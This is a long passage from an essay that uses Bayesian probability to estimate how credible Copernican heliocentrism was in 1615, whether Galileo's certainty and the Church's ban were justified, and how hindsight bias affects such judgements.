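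Some of the pressure, however, worked against Tycho. In 1615 Giovanni Camerota, who examined Giuseppe Biancani's new book for the Jesuits, told him to remove his praise of heretical astronomers. Camerota's examples included Maestlin and Rothmann, who had defended Copernicus, but also Tycho, a Lutheran. Jesuits who moved towards Tycho's system had to overcome some suspicion, so their support for it is a little more informative than Vanin allows.

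Fear also cannot explain why Copernicus had so few followers before Galileo's discoveries. Tredwell and Barker find that Copernicans before 1610 had no major problem reconciling the system with religion, and that Catholics and Protestants both defended it in print. The system won about a dozen converts in more than sixty years, which suggests that most astronomers who knew the arguments did not find them convincing. An astronomer's silence in 1590 was therefore better evidence of his opinion than a Jesuit's silence in 1615, and a Catholic's silence after the decree of March 1616 was very weak evidence.

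If a reader believed Dini, he should have given the consensus less weight, perhaps a factor close to 1 instead of 2. But he should not have counted the silent Jesuits as additional evidence for Copernicus, since they had seen the same sky through the same telescopes and read the same books as their colleagues.

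## What probability does the evidence support?

By the end of 1615, a careful reader had evidence from the planets, the telescope, the stars, Kepler's work on Mars and the opinions of experts. Some of it supported heliocentrism and some counted against it. The calculation below combines this evidence. It is only an illustration, because careful people would choose different figures, but it shows which of those disagreements change the answer. Nobody in 1615 reasoned this way, since the mathematical theory of probability began in 1654.

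For this purpose, the proposed systems fall into three groups:

- Ptolemy: at least Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Earth.
- Tycho: all five planets circle the Sun, but the Earth does not. This includes the systems of Ursus and Origanus, in which the Earth spins in place.
- Copernicus: the Earth circles the Sun once a year. This includes Kepler's system.

Suppose the reader starts with a prior of 55% for Ptolemy, 30% for Tycho and 15% for Copernicus. Copernicus starts so low because these priors already include the objections from physics, such as the tower argument and Aristotle's account of heavy matter. Counting those objections again later would be a mistake.

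The priors leave out the planets' regular motions, even though astronomers had known these for centuries and nobody ever weighed the systems without them. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that if a fact is already known, its probability is 1, and Bayes' rule then seems to imply that it cannot support any theory. Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, replies that the support depends on how probable each rival theory makes the fact, regardless of when anyone learned it. A prior of 15% is therefore what the reader would believe with the planets' regularities set aside, which is harder to pin down than a credence someone actually held.

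### The calculation

The philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended in 1990 the form of Bayes' rule that handles several rival theories at once:

$$P(T_i\mid E)=\frac{P(T_i)\,P(E\mid T_i)}{\sum_j P(T_j)\,P(E\mid T_j)}.$$

Each theory's prior is multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that theory is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the theories' updated probabilities, which add up to 1.

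The planets' regularities and the phases of Venus, considered first, together reduce the probability of Ptolemy's system to about 1%, which is simplest to treat as zero. Tycho's and Copernicus's systems fit this evidence about equally well, so their probabilities stay in a ratio of 2 to 1, with Tycho's rising to 67% and Copernicus's to 33%.

Two kinds of evidence then separate them. The missing parallax and the apparent sizes of the stars count against Copernicus. Kepler's discovery that the Earth's speed varies as a planet's does counts for him. A cautious reader might put the stars at 10 to 1 against and Kepler's results at 3 to 1 for. The odds of Copernicus to Tycho are then

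$$\frac{0.15}{0.30}\times\frac{1}{10}\times 3=0.15,$$

which is a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13%. A generous reader might put the stars at only 3 to 1 against and the evidence on the other side at 10 to 1, which gives

$$\frac{0.15}{0.30}\times\frac{1}{3}\times 10=1.67,$$

or 63%.

| Stage | Copernicus, cautious reader | Copernicus, generous reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 15% | 15% |
| After the planets and Venus | 33% | 33% |
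| After the stars | 5% | 14% |
| After Kepler | 13% | 63% |

The cautious figures are fairly easy to defend. A reader who trusted the stars' discs and found giant stars implausible would get about 12 to 1 against Copernicus, and the Earth's uneven speed seems to justify at most 3 to 1 in his favor. The generous figures are harder to defend. To reduce the odds from the stars to 3 to 1 against, a reader must doubt the discs, find giant stars not too implausible and allow for stars 100 million times as far away as the Sun. To reach 10 to 1 in favor of Copernicus, the reader must add Jupiter's moons, worth at most about 1.4 to 1, and the fact that all five planets sometimes appear to move backward, worth at most 6 to 1.

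Neither reader has counted the consensus or Scripture. For someone who had already weighed the arguments, each favoured a resting Earth by a factor of between 1 and 2. A reader who used 2 for both would divide the odds that the Earth moves by 4, which lowers a probability of 13% to 4% and one of 63% to 29%.

### Which judgements drive the result?

The high prior for Ptolemy's system hardly affects the answer. A reader who started with 85% for Ptolemy, 10% for Tycho and 5% for Copernicus would reach the same 13% or 63%, because the ratio of Tycho to Copernicus is still 2 to 1. Most learned Europeans disagreed with Copernicus because they followed Ptolemy. Once Ptolemy's system is ruled out, the strength of their former belief in it is almost no evidence about whether the Earth moves.

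The final probability of Copernicus depends heavily on the starting ratio of Copernicus to Tycho. If Copernicus starts at 5% and Tycho stays at 30%, the cautious reader ends at 5% for Copernicus instead of 13%. The table gives the final probability of Copernicus for three starting ratios. Its middle column is for a reader who thinks the evidence from the stars and the evidence from Kepler's results cancel out.

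| Prior odds, Copernicus to Tycho | Cautious | Evidence cancels out | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| 1 to 2 | 13% | 33% | 63% |
| 1 to 1 | 23% | 50% | 77% |

Each of the three main judgements, about the prior, the stars and Kepler, can change the odds by a factor of about 3. Salmon describes the usual hope that evidence will outweigh differences between priors, so that even crude estimates of them will do, but adds that this requires people to agree about the likelihoods. In 1615 they did not agree, and too few pieces of evidence distinguished Copernicus's system from Tycho's to make up for that.

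It also makes some difference how completely the phases of Venus refute Ptolemy. Rosenkrantz gets a factor of only 3 to 1 from them. He treats Ptolemy's theory as saying that the centre of Venus's epicycle is somewhere on the line from the Earth to the Sun. There are then three possibilities:

- the centre is close to the Sun, with the Sun inside the epicycle;
- the centre is beyond the Sun, with the Sun outside the epicycle;
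- the centre is nearer than the Sun, with the Sun outside the epicycle.

Only the first gives the phases that Galileo saw. Copernicus's theory implies it, while Ptolemy's gives it one chance in three.

On this count, Ptolemy's system keeps a third of its prior probability. If the reader also ignores the planets' regularities, the cautious estimate for Copernicus falls from 13% to 9%, and the generous one from 63% to 51%. But the remaining third consists of versions in which Venus circles the Sun, which few of Ptolemy's followers had believed before the telescope. The factor is low mainly because this count treats a repaired system as part of the original.

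Copernicus's system may need no extra credence for its elegance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has argued that giving such a bonus to good explanations conflicts with Bayes' rule, and *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2014) suggests that the bonus is unnecessary, using Copernicus, Ptolemy and the planets' backward motion as its main case. An explanation is better when it relies on a theory's core and not on added assumptions, and such a theory already gives the evidence a higher likelihood. A reader who has counted the regularities against Ptolemy has therefore counted the elegance too. Elegance would favor Copernicus only slightly over Tycho in any case, since the core of Tycho's system explains most of the same facts.

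### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios can exaggerate the case for Copernicus when the facts behind them are related. Two facts in his favour are that the Sun's speed in Tycho's system is between those of Venus and Mars, so that all five planets run backward, and that this speed varies by the same rule as the planets' speeds. In both respects the Sun moves as a planet in the Earth's place would, so a follower of Tycho who has accepted the first fact should be less surprised by the second.

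Suppose he gives a 20% chance that the Sun moves in every way like such a planet. If it does, both facts are as probable for him as for a Copernican, who gives the first a probability of 1 and the second 0.9. If it does not, he gives the first a chance of 1 in 6 and the second a chance of 1 in 4. Taken separately, the facts favour Copernicus by 3 to 1 and 2.4 to 1, which multiply to about 7 to 1. But the probability of both facts in Tycho's system is

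$$0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{4}=0.213,$$

so together they favour Copernicus by 0.9/0.213, or only 4.2 to 1.

More facts of this kind could never raise the ratio above 5 to 1 for this reader, because he puts a fifth of his belief in Tycho's system on versions that predict them all. Even with the full 1.4 to 1 from Jupiter's moons, a reader needs to start below about 14%, instead of 20%, to reach 10 to 1. If the generous reader starts at 20%, his final probability drops from 63% to about 50%. With the stars at 7 to 1 against Copernicus and Jupiter's moons at 1.2 to 1 for him, it drops to about 26%, which is a reasonable middle estimate.

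A similar overlap affects the evidence from the stars. Thomason points out in a footnote, which Crupi highlights, that if Saturn's backward motion is an effect of the Earth's motion, we can easily see it against the stars only if they are much farther away than Saturn. A Copernican could therefore infer from Saturn alone that the stars are distant, and Crupi suggests that the missing parallax might then count as a success for heliocentrism.

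Saturn's motion makes the missing parallax easier for a Copernican to explain, but that gain is offset because the motion itself was not certain to be visible. If the stars are anywhere from 10 to 1,000,000 times as far away as the Sun, with each tenfold step equally probable, there is a 43% chance that they are too far away for Tycho to have detected a shift. If Saturn's motion shows that they are at least 100 times as far away, that chance rises to 54%. But on the same assumptions, there was only an 80% chance that the stars would be far enough away to reveal Saturn's motion. The probability of both observations is therefore 80% of 54%, or 43%, the same as for the missing parallax alone.

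### Different claims, different answers

These figures are for the claim that the Earth circles the Sun once a year. Other parts of Copernicus's theory deserve quite different credences.

| Claim | Reasonable credence in 1615 |
|---|---|
| Venus circles the Sun | about 99% |
| All five planets circle the Sun | 90% to 95% |
| The Earth spins daily | 35% to 80% |
| The Earth circles the Sun yearly | 5% to 63% |
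| Copernicus's own circles are exact | under 1% |

The second figure is lower than the first because the phases of Venus left open what Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle.

The Earth's spin is more probable than its yearly motion, because in practice anyone who believed in the yearly motion also believed in the spin, and some people who kept the Earth at the center accepted the spin alone. If a quarter to a half of the probability of Tycho's group belongs to systems with a spinning central Earth, like those of Ursus and Origanus, the cautious reader gives the spin a probability between 35% and 57%, and the generous reader between 72% and 81%.

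Copernicus's exact circles had almost no chance of being right, because tables computed from them were off by degrees for some planets, and Kepler had already found better orbits. Rejecting those circles did not weaken the case for a moving Earth. Rosenkrantz thinks a slight change to a simple Sun-centred model would have made it more accurate than any earlier one. The model needed off-centre circles, planets that move at a steady rate as seen from an equant point, and slightly tilted orbits whose planes all pass through the Sun.

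In 1615, the question "Was Copernicus right?" was too ambiguous to have a single probability. The right probability could have been below 1% or close to 100%, depending on which claim the question referred to.

### What have scholars concluded?

Modern scholars disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem wrote in 1908 that "logic sides with Osiander, Bellarmine, and Urban VIII" (the pope when the Inquisition tried Galileo). Duhem meant that Kepler and Galileo were wrong to think that agreement with observations could prove a system true. His argument, like Bellarmine's standard of proof, doesn't settle how probable it was that the Earth moved.

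Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1957 that the harmony of Copernicus's system could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup" of mathematical astronomers. This is too harsh, since the regularities in the planets' motions were real evidence against Ptolemy.

Salmon calls Tycho's system "clearly the best available theory" until Newton. He gives the phases of Venus a likelihood of 1 on Copernicus's system and 0 on Ptolemy's. He sees no reasonable way, before Newton, to put a number on the chance of observing no parallax if the Earth moves, but he considers the enormous distance of the stars an implausible assumption made to save the theory. Tycho's system avoids both problems. Copernicus's system could still have had a probability of up to nearly a half, since the best of several theories need only be more probable than each of the others. Salmon's comparison also leaves out Kepler's work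 on the Earth's speed, which is the best reason to think Copernicus's system was not much less probable than Tycho's.

Christopher Graney, whose studies recovered much of the argument from star sizes, goes further. In a passage that Crupi quotes, he writes that mid-seventeenth-century science supported geocentrism. That claim cannot simply be applied to 1615, because the evidence had changed by the 1650s. Riccioli had measured the stars' discs through a telescope, but Copernicans also had Kepler's law of periods and Gassendi's test on the galley.

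On the other side, the historian Noel Swerdlow wrote in 2004 that Copernicus had very good reasons to believe his theory "and quite a lot of them". He blamed Duhem's influence for the opposite view. But there could also have been good reasons to doubt the theory, and he doesn't say here how strong either set of reasons was. Finocchiaro thinks Galileo's *Dialogue* established that the arguments for a moving Earth were stronger than those for a resting one. But the *Dialogue* came out in 1632 and argued mainly against Ptolemy. Finocchiaro lists what was still missing in 1615: the parallax, a physics of the moving Earth, and published answers to the objections from mechanics and Scripture.

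*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* argues that most people today, given only the evidence of the time, would have rejected heliocentrism. When one reader concluded that there had been no evidence for heliocentrism, the author replied in the comments that he had emphasised the case for geocentrism to correct what schools teach, and that he thinks heliocentrism was the more plausible view. He cited the signs Galileo found that the Earth was not unique and the mathematical beauty of the heliocentric system, both of which count mostly against Ptolemy.

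Another commenter proposed that a sensible person would have given heliocentrism and geocentrism each a probability between 10% and 50%. The range for heliocentrism is close to the results above. The range for geocentrism is too low if geocentrism includes Tycho's system, unless the commenter wanted to leave a large probability for theories that nobody had yet proposed.

### How clever must an ideal reasoner be?

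Bayes' rule is usually stated for a perfect logician, who assigns a probability of 1 to every mathematical truth, including those nobody has proved. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Taking it literally would greatly change the probability that a reasoner should have given heliocentrism in 1615.

Newton later proved that Kepler's rule of equal areas in equal times must hold if a planet would otherwise move in a straight line and a force keeps pulling it towards the Sun. His proof needs only triangles:

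1. With no force, the planet covers equal distances along a straight line in equal short intervals. Lines from the Sun to the ends of these steps form triangles with equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal.
2. A pull towards the Sun at the end of a step moves the planet's next position parallel to the line from the Sun to the planet.
3. The new triangle has that line as its base and the same height as before, so its area does not change.

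Using only mathematics that Euclid knew, a logically omniscient reader of Kepler would have noticed at once that a pull towards the Sun explains the uneven speeds of both the Earth and the other planets. Tycho's system would still have required another cause to carry the Sun and the planets round the Earth.

He would also have found Kepler's law of periods ten years before Kepler published it in 1619. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.88 years to circle it. The cube of 1.52 is 3.51 and the square of 1.88 is 3.53. For the Earth both numbers are 1. The distances and periods were in Copernicus's book, but Kepler, who was looking for such a pattern, took more than twenty years to see it.

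A reasonable standard for what people should have believed in 1615 is what a competent astronomer could have worked out within a few months from the information then in circulation. He could have compared the three systems, calculated the stars' sizes and estimated how far a falling ball should drift on a spinning Earth. But it would be unfair to expect him to invent Newton's mechanics.

Inertia and diffraction are facts about the world, so logic alone cannot establish them. A perfect logician who had never seen a ball fall on a moving ship could not deduce where it would land. He could only give the possibilities some credence, and for that he did not need the full theory. He needed only to ask whether a falling ball might keep the ground's motion, as Copernicus, Digges and Bruno had suggested in print, and whether a new instrument might make points of light look like discs. Credences of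 60% to 90% for the first and 10% to 40% for the second already allow for both. It was a mistake never to consider that the instrument might produce the discs, but a reader could reasonably give that possibility 20% without being able to explain how it happened.

### Theories nobody had thought of

The calculation also assumes that one of the three groups of systems is correct. Salmon discusses the philosopher Abner Shimony's proposal that reasoners should always reserve some probability for a "catchall", the hypothesis that nobody has yet thought of the right theory. On this proposal, no serious scientist's theory should get a prior near zero, because such theories sometimes succeed. But science is hard, so each theory should get a fairly low prior and the catchall a fairly high one.

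In 1615 a reader would have been rash to expect the existing account of the planets' orbits to survive in detail. Of the five systems that Roeslin compared in 1597, three were less than ten years old, and Kepler added another in 1609.

Nobody can say how probable an unknown theory makes the evidence, so Bayes' rule cannot properly update the probability of the catchall. Salmon avoids this problem by comparing only the theories that people have proposed. For the cautious reader, the ratio of Copernicus's probability to Tycho's stays at 0.15 to 1 whether the catchall gets 1% or 60%.

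The catchall has only a modest effect on the probability that the Earth moves. The list of systems was incomplete, but in each unknown theory the Earth either circles the Sun or does not. In Newton's theory, unknown in 1615, it does. If a reader reserves 20% for unknown theories and, knowing nothing about them, divides it equally between the two possibilities, the cautious answer rises from 13% to 20% and the generous one falls from 63% to 60%. If he divides it in the same proportion as the known theories, on the grounds that the unknown ones must also explain the stars, neither answer changes.

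Theories unknown in 1615 might have made the question itself seem confused. A commenter on *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* argues that heliocentrism was only slightly less mistaken than geocentrism, because modern physics has no privileged centre and the Sun moves around the solar system's centre of mass. That is a good objection to Copernicus's claim that the Sun is the motionless centre of the universe. It is much weaker against his claim that the Earth travels round the Sun, which still predicts a yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that Tycho's system, as he described it, does not.

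### One number or a range?

Some philosophers hold that a rational person always has an exact credence, even if he cannot say what it is, because he must be willing to take one side of a bet at any price. Others think that weak or disputed evidence justifies only a range of credences. Salmon sees priors as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, and allows that some people may prefer to state them as intervals.

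When the weight of the evidence is in dispute, learning more can widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a reader cannot choose between prior odds of 1 to 6 and 1 to 2. Once Ptolemy's system is ruled out, his credence in Copernicus is between 14% and 33%. He then studies the evidence from the stars and Kepler but cannot choose between the cautious and generous factors. His range is now 5% to 63%, three times as wide as before.

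He has learned about two large considerations on opposite sides, so he is right to be less sure where the balance lies. But he can't use the range by itself to decide how to bet, or whether to spend a year on Kepler's tables. For that he must give some values in the range more weight than others, and averaging them that way gives a single number. The middle estimate of 26% is one such number, though another careful reader could have reached 15% or 45% without making an error.

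The single number also doesn't show how easily the credence could change. A commenter on the same essay suggests comparing a credence with the size of the change expected from the next experiment. By that measure, 26% was a very unstable credence in 1615. If the reader had watched the Moon pass in front of a bright star and seen the star vanish at once, he would have learned that the star's apparent disc was not real. Only the missing parallax would then have been left as evidence from the stars against a moving Earth. The strength of that evidence would have fallen from 7 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and his credence in a moving Earth would have doubled to about 52%.

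## Was Galileo justified in dissenting?

Galileo disagreed with most of the learned world in 1615, but dissent can mean at least four things, and each needs its own justification:

- Holding a higher credence than one's peers requires only a defensible reading of the evidence.
- Being certain requires evidence that all but rules out the alternatives.
- Working on a minority theory requires a reasonable chance that the work will pay off, considering how many people are already doing it.
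- Urging others to accept a theory requires an honest account of the evidence, including the evidence against it.

A prospector who thinks there is a one in five chance of copper under a hill may have good reason to drill there, but not to be sure of finding it or to tell investors that he is sure.

### How sure was Galileo?

Galileo was careful in print. Kelly argues that before 1616 he had never asserted that Copernicus's theory was true, and that this embarrassed the cardinals, who could find no book of his to ban.

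Galileo's letters were less careful. In January 1614 Giovanni Battista Baliani, a Genoese with an interest in physics, wrote to him about his book on sunspots. Baliani noticed that Galileo seemed to approve of Copernicus. But Baliani thought that Venus, Jupiter's moons and the sunspots showed only that the heavens are fluid, which made Tycho's opinion more probable than Copernicus's.

Galileo replied on 12 March that he considered Copernicus's opinion certain ("la tengo sicura"). His reasons were the observations Baliani had mentioned, Copernicus's other arguments, and many of his own that he thought conclusive. This is the letter in which he wrote that Tycho's view kept the main difficulties of Ptolemy's. He added that nothing in Copernicus gave him the slightest misgiving, and that the objections Tycho had raised in certain letters troubled him least of all. He probably meant Tycho's printed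 letters to Rothmann, which include the argument from the sizes of the stars.

Kelly's claim therefore holds for Galileo's books but not for his correspondence. The letter also contradicts Galileo's 1633 testimony to the Inquisition. Under threat of torture, he said that before the decree of 1616 he had thought the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus equally possible.

The evidence supported a credence of between 5% and 63% that the Earth circles the Sun. If Galileo meant 99% by "certain", his odds were 99 to 1, about 60 times the odds at the top of that range. People often say they are certain when they mean something weaker, but even at 90%, his odds would have been more than five times those at the top of the range.

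Galileo also had his unpublished work on motion, which weakened the physical objections that are part of the reason Copernicus started at odds of 1 to 2 against Tycho. If the work removed those objections completely, the starting odds might rise to 1 to 1, and the generous figures would then give 77%. Galileo could reasonably have thought the Earth's motion more likely than not, and much more likely than his peers did, but he could not reasonably have been certain of it. To the extent that he was, his certainty was epistemic luck, even if a more modest belief would not have been.

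Finocchiaro defends Galileo as a model of rationality, partly because Galileo understood the arguments against his own views and appreciated their strength. In Finocchiaro's account, by 1615 Galileo judged the Earth's motion more probable than its rest but knew that the case was not conclusive. That judgment is close to what the evidence allowed. But Galileo was not at all troubled by Tycho's objections, even though the best of them had no good published answer, and this is hard to reconcile with Finocchiaro's account.

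The philosopher Pruss suggests that Galileo should have said his argument made Copernicus's system highly probable, not certain. Medieval theologians often argued that God probably did something because it was fitting and within his power. Galileo could have argued similarly that God had probably chosen the more elegant arrangement. This would have been a better claim than certainty, but "highly" is still too strong, since Tycho's system shared most of that elegance.

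### The case he made to others

In 1615 Galileo wrote more cautiously in his *Considerations on the Copernican Opinion*, which he aimed at the people deciding whether to condemn the theory. He called it "very prudent" not to believe that a demonstration of the Earth's motion existed until someone had shown one. He asked only that the authorities examine the arguments with the utmost severity, and said that if the Copernicans were not more than ninety percent right, the authorities could dismiss them.

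Galileo offered to put the question to a vote among people who had thoroughly studied both sides, with each opposing vote worth ten of his. He would have needed 91 out of 100 voters and would almost certainly have lost. Kepler and Maestlin would have voted with him, but Longomontanus and Origanus, who both knew the subject well, thought the Earth rotates but stays in place.

Galileo lists Origanus among his supporters, along with the ancient Greeks Heraclides and Ecphantus, but all three had the Earth only spin in place. The list shows that many able people had believed the Earth moved in some way, but it is much weaker support for a yearly journey round the Sun.

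The essay also contains a clever argument about converts. Galileo wrote that every Copernican had once believed the opposite. He argued that only people who can follow the reasons are persuaded by them, and that such people are not persuaded by bad ones. He concluded that anyone who changes his mind must have met good reasons, so one Copernican is worth more as an authority than a hundred opponents.

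A convert's opinion can be better evidence than that of someone who never considered the question. But nearly all the first followers of any new doctrine are converts, whether the doctrine is true or false. Galileo also claimed that no convert ever returned to his former view, although Rothmann and Zúñiga both had. People also change their minds for bad reasons. In February 1614 Galileo's friend Castelli wrote to him about a Genoese priest who came to believe that the Earth moves solely because opponents of the idea argued so badly. One of them had told the priest that the Earth must be at rest because every morning he found his bedroom door where he had left it.

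A more serious fault is that the essay does not discuss Tycho's system. Galileo argues that the Earth either moves or does not, that the common system cannot account for the appearances, and that the Copernican one can. This is true if the common system is Ptolemy's. But Baliani had put Tycho's alternative to him only a year earlier, and a reader who relied on the essay would not have learned of it.

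Galileo was justified in asking for a hearing, since a theory needs only a modest probability to deserve one. But as an argument for accepting heliocentrism, the essay left out what its readers most needed to know.

### Working on a theory that is probably false

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He applied the distinction to research traditions, which are families of theories that share basic assumptions and methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, he held that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. A young tradition can therefore be the best one to pursue even if it has solved far fewer problems in total.

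By this rule Copernicus's system was attractive in 1615. Kepler's orbits and most of the telescopic discoveries were less than seven years old and had come from Copernicans, though Tycho's followers could adopt them too. But the rule needs a way of counting problems, and the encyclopedia raises the question of whether the motions of the planets are one problem or eight. A follower of Tycho could also object that the sizes of the stars were a large problem on which Copernicans had made little progress.

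*Towards a Richer Model of Man*, a critique of Laudan, doubts that the scientific community of Galileo's day pursued Copernicus's theory in the way the rule recommends. This is a fair objection to the rule as a description of what scientists do, but the rule may still be good advice. If so, it would imply that too few people were working on the theory.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that an experiment in 1787 moves the support for the old theory of combustion from 0.51 to 0.49, and every rational chemist changes sides. Each has followed the evidence, but the field as a whole has chosen poorly, because everyone is now working on a theory that is only slightly better supported than its rival. Kitcher adds that someone working alone would have little reason to pursue the weaker theory, and that doing so makes sense only in a community where others are already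 working on the stronger one.

He makes this exact with a simple model. Suppose that $n$ people working on an approach have a chance

$$p\,(1-e^{-kn})$$

of success, where $p$ is the chance that the approach would succeed with unlimited effort and $k$ measures how quickly effort pays off. Each extra person helps, but less than the one before. If two approaches cannot both succeed, and $N$ people are available, the best number to put on the favourite is

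$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

With ten astronomers, a favourite approach with $p_1=0.6$, a minority approach with $p_2=0.2$, and $k=0.3$, the formula gives 6.8, so about seven should work on the favourite.

| On the favourite | On the minority approach | Chance that one of them succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 9 | 1 | 61% |
| 7 | 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% |
| 0 | 10 | 19% |

The tenth person on the favoured approach adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, while the first person on the minority approach adds five, even though that approach is a third as promising. In this example, moving one person to the minority approach is worthwhile as long as its chance of success with unlimited effort is more than about 4%.

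These figures do not transfer directly to 1615, because the chance that a theory is true differs from the chance that work on it will succeed. But they do show why a credence of 26%, or even 10%, could justify years of work. Copernicus's system was also neglected, with perhaps five committed supporters of any standing still alive. Galileo had better telescopes than almost anyone else, and much of his work, including his study of falling bodies, would have been useful whether the Earth or the Sun moved. Before 1609, by Finocchiaro's account, he still thought that the arguments against Copernicus outweighed those in favour, and his research on motion served the theory only indirectly.

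### What about all the theories that fail?

Most minority theories fail, and the people who work on them could have done something else. Kitcher gives one example of failure and one of success. The chemist Joseph Priestley kept defending the old theory of combustion long after most of his colleagues had dropped it, and never revived it. In the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit defended continental drift when calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent, and his side eventually won. Historians of science write much more about people like du Toit than about the many whose ideas failed, so it is easy to overestimate how often stubbornness succeeds.

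But an approach can be worth pursuing even if it usually fails. In the example above, the three astronomers on the minority approach fail 88% of the time, yet the field is better off with them working on it.

A stronger objection is that some approaches need many people before they produce anything. Kitcher considers this with a second formula, in which returns are slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If it takes all ten astronomers to get the full benefit of an approach, putting everyone on the favourite gives a 60% chance of success, while a split of seven and three gives only 51%. Three people are too few to make much progress, and the other seven are slower without them. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* goes further and argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's well-known later model fails to show that dividing the work brings any gain in knowledge.

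Whether a dissenter helps depends on the kind of work. Astronomy in 1615 looked more like work that one person could do alone than work that needed many people. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars largely on his own from observations Tycho had already made, and a single observer with a good telescope could discover the phases of Venus. The leading theory would therefore have lost little if a few astronomers had worked on a rival instead.

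Kitcher suggests that fields may benefit from people who are less rational than their colleagues. Galileo may have worked so hard because he was sure of heliocentrism. That would make his certainty useful to astronomy, but not justified. It may not have been necessary either, since Kepler's friend Fabricius did valuable work on Mars's orbit without accepting Kepler's physics.

### Was the Church the more reasonable party?

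The philosopher Paul Feyerabend sided with the Church. He added a chapter on Galileo's trial to a later edition of *Against Method*, his attack on the idea that science follows fixed rules. In a passage that the astronomer Gray quotes in a lecture, he writes that the Church "kept closer to reason as defined then and, in part, even now" and that it considered the ethical and social consequences of Galileo's views. Feyerabend admitted that he sometimes wrote ironically, but the claim deserves a serious test.

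It is somewhat persuasive as a claim about belief. Bellarmine doubted that anyone could prove the Earth's motion, and doubt was a reasonable response to the evidence. Even the Inquisition's consultants may have been no further from the right credence than Galileo. If that credence was 26%, someone who gave the Earth's motion almost no chance was about 26 percentage points too low, and someone who gave it 99% was 73 points too high. If it was 63%, a generous estimate, Galileo was closer.

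Doubts about the telescope support Feyerabend's case less. Gray describes a demonstration in Bologna in April 1610 at which some of Galileo's twenty guests could not see what he had promised. They were right to be unimpressed, but the Jesuits had confirmed the main discoveries by 1611, so such failures were no longer a good reason for doubt when the Church acted in 1616.

Feyerabend's claim also treats two decisions as one. Bellarmine wanted proof before theologians changed their reading of Scripture. McMullin points out that even this most conservative approach to Scripture does not give theology absolute priority over natural philosophy. Such a demanding standard requires the Copernicans to find better evidence, and it is compatible with any credence in the supported range.

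The Inquisition ordered Galileo not to hold, teach or defend heliocentrism in any way, and the Index banned books that taught it. Forbidding an opinion is different from requiring proof of it, as Bellarmine did, because people will find it hard to collect and publish that proof if they may not defend the theory.

### Could any credence justify a ban?

In the *Considerations*, Galileo argued that the authorities should examine the astronomical arguments for the Earth's motion before they ruled on Scripture. If the arguments failed, the Church could then condemn the idea without risk, and if they succeeded, it would have avoided condemning a truth.

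This is a good argument, but it leaves out the harm of waiting. A churchman who thought the opinion false and dangerous would worry about the people it misled in the meantime. Let $L$ be the harm of condemning the opinion if the Earth does move, $D$ the harm of leaving the question open for some years if the Earth does not move, and $p$ the credence that the Earth moves. If the inquiry eventually finds the answer, condemning at once has an expected harm of $pL$, and waiting has an expected harm of $(1-p)D$.

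Suppose that waiting would do a tenth as much harm, if heliocentrism were false, as a mistaken condemnation. At a credence of 26% in heliocentrism, condemning at once has about three and a half times the expected harm of waiting. At 63%, it has 17 times the expected harm. At 5%, the expected harm is $0.05L$ for condemning and $0.095L$ for waiting, so condemning is better. A reader at the bottom of the range who feared greatly for people's faith could therefore have defended a ban.

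But the Church had other choices. In March 1615 a friend in Rome told Galileo that he had spoken with Bellarmine, who did not expect a ban on Copernicus's book. According to his letter, in Famous Trials' *March 3, 1615*, Bellarmine thought the worst outcome would be marginal notes saying that Copernicus meant his theory only to save the appearances. Such notes would have warned the faithful and left astronomers free to argue. If they prevented half the harm of waiting, their expected harm at a credence of 5% would be $0.0475L$, slightly less than that of a ban. Their advantage over a ban grows at higher credences.

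After 1620 the Church let Catholics read Copernicus's book again, with about a dozen passages changed, and it did not stop anyone from observing the sky. It was much stricter about arguments that the Earth really moves, and over time this affected how people discussed the evidence. In 1638 the pope let Castelli visit Galileo only on condition that they did not talk about the Earth's motion, on pain of automatic excommunication. In 1641 the Tuscan ambassador to Venice wrote to Galileo that a Captain Pieroni had seen the stars shift through a telescope, which would have been the missing parallax. Galileo began his answer by declaring that Catholics must not doubt that Copernicus's system was false. He waited until later in the letter to make the useful point that ordinary instruments were not precise enough to measure so small a shift.

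When evidence could change a decision, a ban that stops people from gathering it holds back knowledge. Bellarmine had said that a demonstration would change the decision, and a 5% credence in heliocentrism was not low enough to make looking for evidence pointless.

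## How does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

Everyone who judges Galileo or the Inquisition today knows that the Earth moves, and this can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, so heliocentrism seems to have been more probable in 1615 than the evidence then justified. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better because it turned out well, even to someone who knows what the odds were. A person who agrees that a bet had a one in ten chance of winning, but calls it wise because it won, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

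### How large is hindsight bias?

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence stating a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

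In one version, students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, and students who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. Students always gave an outcome a higher average probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points overall, whether or not the report was true. The report roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

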